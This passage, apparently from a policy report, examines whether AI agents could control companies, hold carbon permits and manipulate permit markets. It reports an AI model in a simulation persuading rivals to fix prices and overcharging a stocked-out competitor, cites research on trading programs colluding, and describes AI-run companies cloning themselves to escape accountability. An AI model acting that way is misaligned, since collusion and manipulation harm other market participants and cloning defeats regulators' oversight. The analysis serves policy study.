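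A Missouri bill comes closest to dealing with permits. It would bar AI from owning any property, including digital assets, and from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, according to *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026). A bill the Ohio General Assembly has considered would also keep AI out of company management.

The bans already in force have a narrower effect. According to AI Frontiers, they do not settle whether an AI without legal personhood can run a company that has it. The Oklahoma bill would not change the status of existing corporations, according to BillTrack50. A permit buyer would normally be a company, so these laws leave open the most practical route, which is for an AI to buy permits through a company it runs.

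### Can it act through a company?

A company can own permits and let a program choose its trades, as many trading firms already do with other assets. It is less clear whether a company can exist with no human in control.

The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that an AI agent can lawfully buy control. In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), he starts from the premise that an agreement can direct what a company does and can refer to a program's output. The founder of a limited liability company (LLC) could agree that the company will always follow a program's output, and then withdraw as its only member. The company would own the permits, and the program would in effect run the company.

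One reply is that the model LLC law that many American states follow dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern (2019) answers that keeping a single member would make little difference if a contract stopped that person from changing the operating agreement. He compares this to a company with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, so that in practice none of them has any power.

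Others expect judges to block the arrangement because it is too unlike anything the law has dealt with, because they fear powerful robots, or because the law exists to serve people. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, rejects these objections, but no court seems to have tested his argument. The arrangement may need only one jurisdiction that allows it, since courts usually apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its internal affairs, even when it does business elsewhere.

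The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepts much of this reasoning and finds it alarming. *Algorithmic Entities* (2021) argues that governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they register, so they cannot tell which ones have no human controller. Jurisdictions also compete for companies' business, and companies can easily move between them, so it is hard for any single government to keep out those with no human controller.

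Government Technology reported that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, thought an AI agent probably could not start an LLC in the state, because the rules contain various "human touches". More than two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are registered there. She was referring to an agent forming a company by itself, whereas Bayern's founder is a person who later leaves.

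Delaware has since proposed a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) explains that this "artificial intelligence company" could hold and sell property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. A single member would have to keep it adequately funded. The state would test such companies for 30 months and could suspend one or ask a court to dissolve it.

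The draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), requires fairly close human oversight. The applicant must be an existing Delaware entity, must name a person as its contact, and must swear that it can shut the agent down. Officials can audit its records. They can also exempt it from some state rules, but only if the agency responsible for each rule agrees. A Delaware agency could not waive California's holding limit or the EU's ban on market manipulation.

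The plan matters for permits because Delaware belongs to the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, the northeastern carbon market, which has no holding limit. If the bill passed, an AI-managed company could in principle accumulate a large stock of permits there. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the draft had not been introduced by 19 November 2026, and that it would exempt many of the companies' records from the state's freedom of information law. In October, James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, demanded documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

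A bill from Argentina's government would create "non-human corporations" that need no human shareholders. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, found that even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative and a human founder with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is set up.

### Getting an account

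Owning permits also requires a registry account, and registries require people to be involved. In the EU, each account needs at least two human adults as authorised representatives, who must prove their identity and address and provide a criminal record check. A company opening an account must also name the people who ultimately own or control it and show that it has a bank account in the European Economic Area.

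CARB runs its own identity checks on the people who use California's registry. Each account needs a main representative and at least one alternate, who must supply identity documents and evidence of an American bank account. Traders with no emissions must be based in the United States. The northeastern market also requires a human representative for each account.

These rules would stop a program from registering by itself but do not require the representatives to make the decisions. Two employees could approve every trade a program recommended without thinking about any of them. The checks still give the regulator a list of people to question, and someone who could lose their job or go to prison may hesitate before approving a strange purchase.

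A trader could avoid the registry by buying only futures, but it would then need an account with a broker, which would also ask who the customer was. It also could not take delivery of the permits without a registry account.

### Whose agent is it?

Suppose a fund gives a program €1 billion to trade EU permits. The fund owns the permits, keeps the profits and can switch the program off. Legally, this is an ordinary fund, so it can buy 30% of the permits in circulation if a human-run fund can.

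An agent acting for itself would be different. Suppose a company's agreement requires it to follow a program, nobody can change the program, and the company spends its profits on more permits and computing power. A registry might see the same documents in both cases, including a member's name and two human representatives. To tell the companies apart, an official would need to find out who could stop the program and where the money went.

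A single AI agent could operate through many companies. If one agent directed the 17 owners needed to hold half of California's 2026 permit budget, those owners might have no shareholders or directors in common. California's ban on holding permits for someone else is meant to catch arrangements like this, but its wording assumes that the someone else is a person or a firm. A court would probably look for the human or company behind the agent, and might struggle to apply the ban if there were none.

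Software is also much easier to copy than a person. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports a warning from two researchers that an AI-run company could escape accountability by cloning itself. Limits on how much each owner may hold work only if officials can count the owners, and requiring two real people for every registry account makes each copy harder to set up.

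Some scholars nevertheless want AI agents to own property. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, cited in an AI Frontiers article, argue that ownership could make advanced agents accountable because they would have something to lose. The article acknowledges that property rights might also help a rogue agent accumulate wealth and power. It suggests narrower restrictions than a ban on personhood, such as keeping AI out of the stock market or away from bank accounts. A ban on bank accounts would also keep an agent out of the European and Californian permit registries, at least under its own name.

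### A program with no stated aim

A program might manipulate a market without being asked to. Suppose the fund tells its program only to make as much money as possible. The program predicts that other firms will be short of permits, buys up the surplus, and sells nothing until the last week before the deadline.

EU law covers this fairly well. The ban on securing a dominant position and fixing prices does not require proof of intent, so the fund could be liable for what its program did. Individuals are liable if they took part in the decision, which would be harder to show if the program decided alone. But investment firms that use trading algorithms must also have controls to prevent the algorithms from being used for market abuse, and must be able to cancel all their orders at once. A firm that ran a program without such controls would break those rules whatever it intended.

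American law is harder to apply to an AI agent because the traditional test for manipulation requires specific intent to cause an artificial price. In past cases, prosecutors found evidence of that intent in the instructions people gave. Michael Coscia, a futures trader convicted in 2015, had commissioned software that placed large orders and cancelled them before anyone could accept them. His programmer testified that Coscia wanted the orders to "pump the market". If a program discovers a squeeze by itself, prosecutors have no such instruction to use as evidence.

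A prosecutor could still look at what the owner did afterwards. If the fund's managers saw the program profit from one shortage and ran it unchanged the following year, they would struggle to call the second squeeze an accident. Some agents also write out their reasoning, which investigators could read as they would a trader's emails. This evidence would be imperfect, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its decisions.

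The American rule against fraud is easier to apply because it covers recklessness. A manager who ignored warnings that the program was spreading false stories might well be reckless, but a program that bought openly and made no statements would not have deceived anyone.

Courts have had to decide whose state of mind counts when programs trade with each other. In 2020 Singapore's highest court considered trades on the cryptocurrency platform Quoine, where a fault had caused programs to exchange currencies at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer knew and believed, because the programs did what he had written. That approach works less well for a program that learns its own strategy, because its programmer may know very little about what it will do.

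Companies are usually liable for what their employees and agents do at work, but software is legally closer to a tool than to an employee. A tool has no intent that a court could attribute to its owner. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law to prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Such a law would not solve the problem of proving intent when no human had any, unless it also specified whose intent to look for.

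People harmed by an AI-managed company might also want to sue its owner. Under the Delaware proposal, the owner would lose its protection from the company's debts if it underfunded the company or used it to commit fraud or deliberately break the law. Otherwise, the owner might lose only its investment. The lawyer Katherine Forrest, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*, says that liability might pass from an AI legal person to its parent company, depending on whether the two had kept their affairs properly separate and whether the parent expected the conduct.

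A permit hoarder would at least have assets to seize. If the company owned €1 billion of permits, a court could use them to pay damages or fines, and selling them would also help end the shortage.

### Can trading programs learn not to compete?

Two people who agree to hold back permits break competition law. Programs might reach the same result without an agreement, and researchers have found that this can happen in simple simulated markets.

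Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two programs set prices for competing products over and over again. The programs began with no knowledge of the market and learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. They could not communicate, but each could see the other's last price. The researchers measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the programs captured:

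gain = (actual profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The gain was typically between 70% and 90%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels hold together. The gain was smaller with more competitors but still above 50% with four.

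Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and California holds only four permit auctions a year. Language models need much less practice because their training already includes text about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put copies of GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds and asked them to maximise long-run profit. Prices soon settled above the competitive level. They were considerably higher when the researchers' instructions stressed protecting long-run profits than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, but the researchers did not tell the models to collude in either case.

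Permit traders buy and sell a financial asset, so *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, is closer to their situation. In its simulated market, a few well-informed programs trade against people who buy and sell for other reasons. A program that trades aggressively on its information moves the price and leaves less profit for the others. The programs learned to trade more cautiously than they would under competition, which raised their profits and made prices reflect the available information less well.

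Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen. With little random trading, the programs could infer from the price that another program had traded too aggressively, and they punished that program. With a lot of random trading, they could not tell, but they still ended up trading cautiously. They abandoned an aggressive strategy if it happened to lose money a few times, so they never learned that it was profitable on average. Programs with the same learning method made the same mistake, and all of them benefited.

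The second mechanism would be especially hard to prosecute because there is no threat or signal to find. Making programs explore more widely might remedy it. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating programs that bought electricity and stored it in batteries, much as a permit saver buys and stores permits. The programs appeared to collude, but poor exploration could be the cause, and a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the programs learned.

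More recent models have colluded openly. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) described a test in which AI models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, persuaded its competitors to fix prices. When a rival ran out of stock, the model also sold it chocolate bars at markups of more than 70%, a small-scale squeeze. The model sometimes seemed to know it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved differently with real customers.

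Evidence from real markets is more limited. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, but had to infer from pricing patterns which ones had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted it, which fits the laboratory results.

No study seems to have shown trading programs colluding in a real permit market. Some conditions at EU auctions favor collusion, since a few firms buy most of the permits and auctions take place several times a week, which gives programs frequent chances to observe one another. But the bidders have different customers and commitments, and any fund or polluter that wants more permits can outbid them. Withholding permits from sale also becomes harder to sustain near a compliance deadline, since a trader who waits too long to sell may be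 left with permits nobody needs.

If programs independently learned to hold back permits, their owners might not have broken any law. American cartel law requires an agreement, and EU law requires at least some coordination. The price-fixing messages in the vending-machine test would look like an ordinary agreement between the companies, so they would be much easier to prosecute than the pattern in the earlier simulations, where the programs sent no messages.

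Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, that trading programs might learn to profit by amplifying market shocks. He wanted firms to test the programs together in simulated markets and set strict limits on their losses. The committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that programs might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. It also thought programs could collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending or knowing it.

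### One adviser for many firms

Firms could also end up coordinating their trades because many of them use the same program. Suppose the two California funds in the earlier example ask the same AI system when to sell, instead of sharing a consultant. CARB does not appear to have ruled on such a case, so what follows is an inference from the wording of its 2026 grouping rules.

The rule about people who know several firms' positions would probably not apply to the system itself, because it refers to "an individual". It might apply to an employee of the AI company who could see both funds' data, as it would to the consultant.

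If the company running the system were a registered commodity trading advisor, CARB would probably group its clients whether a human or a program produced the advice. If the funds let the AI company decide when to sell, they might break the ban on letting someone else control their permits.

The gap is widest for a general-purpose system that is not registered as an adviser and keeps each customer's data separate. If thousands of firms got the same advice from one model to wait for a higher price, the effect could resemble hoarding by a single large owner, even though no one had shared any information. Grouping every customer of a popular AI system under one holding limit would be absurd, since the group might include most of the market. CARB could instead ask firms to report which systems make or recommend their trades, and look for unusually similar behaviour.

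Competition law may cover some of these cases. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using confidential data from competing landlords. RealPage agreed in 2025 to restrict its use of such data. A California law in effect since January 2026 bans using shared pricing algorithms as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Neither the RealPage case nor the California law would obviously apply to a model that gave separate firms the same advice from public information.

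### What would a more capable agent gain?

An AI agent's most useful advantage would be a better forecast of emissions. In the earlier corner, a trader paid €600 for 20 of 110 permits and expected other firms to emit 100 units. If they emitted only 95, the trader could sell just 5 permits at the deadline, for about €450, and would lose €150 if the rest expired. A manipulator therefore needs to know the size of the surplus, which official figures show only late. It is legal to estimate emissions from public data on weather, fuel and electricity, and an agent that did so accurately could limit its attempts to years when a corner would work.

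A capable agent might also bargain better. When A received all 10 permits and charged the small firms a single price, it sold 3.33 permits at €6.67 and made a profit of €16.67. If it could work out the most that each firm would pay for each permit, and charged exactly that, it would sell 5 permits at an average price of €7.50, and its profit after paying for its own cuts would rise to €25. The total abatement cost would fall from €27.78 to the efficient €25, but A would keep the entire gain from trade. The small firms' bill would rise from €44.44 to €50, the same as if they could buy no permits. A could charge these prices only if the small firms did not resell permits to one another.

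Speed would help less. A fast program can split a large purchase into thousands of small orders that are hard to distinguish from ordinary trading. But it cannot make governments auction permits any sooner, and California's registry would reject a transfer above the holding limit however quickly it was arranged.

Other traders would have capable agents too. If polluters used theirs to spot a growing hoard, the hoarder would lose the benefit of secrecy. An agent's advantage therefore depends on its lead over the other agents in the market, and its owner may not be able to count on that lead lasting the several years that a long hoard would take.

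However intelligent an agent was, the government could still issue more permits. Even an agent that predicted official decisions perfectly could not overrule them, though it might try to influence them. Companies can lawfully lobby for a tighter cap, and an agent that owned permits could draft submissions, commission studies and argue its case to every legislator involved. In the EU, the agent or its owner would have to disclose the holding when commenting publicly on the price. Disclosure would make the agent's arguments easier to discount, but some of them might still be right, in which case a tighter cap would benefit both the climate and the hoarder.
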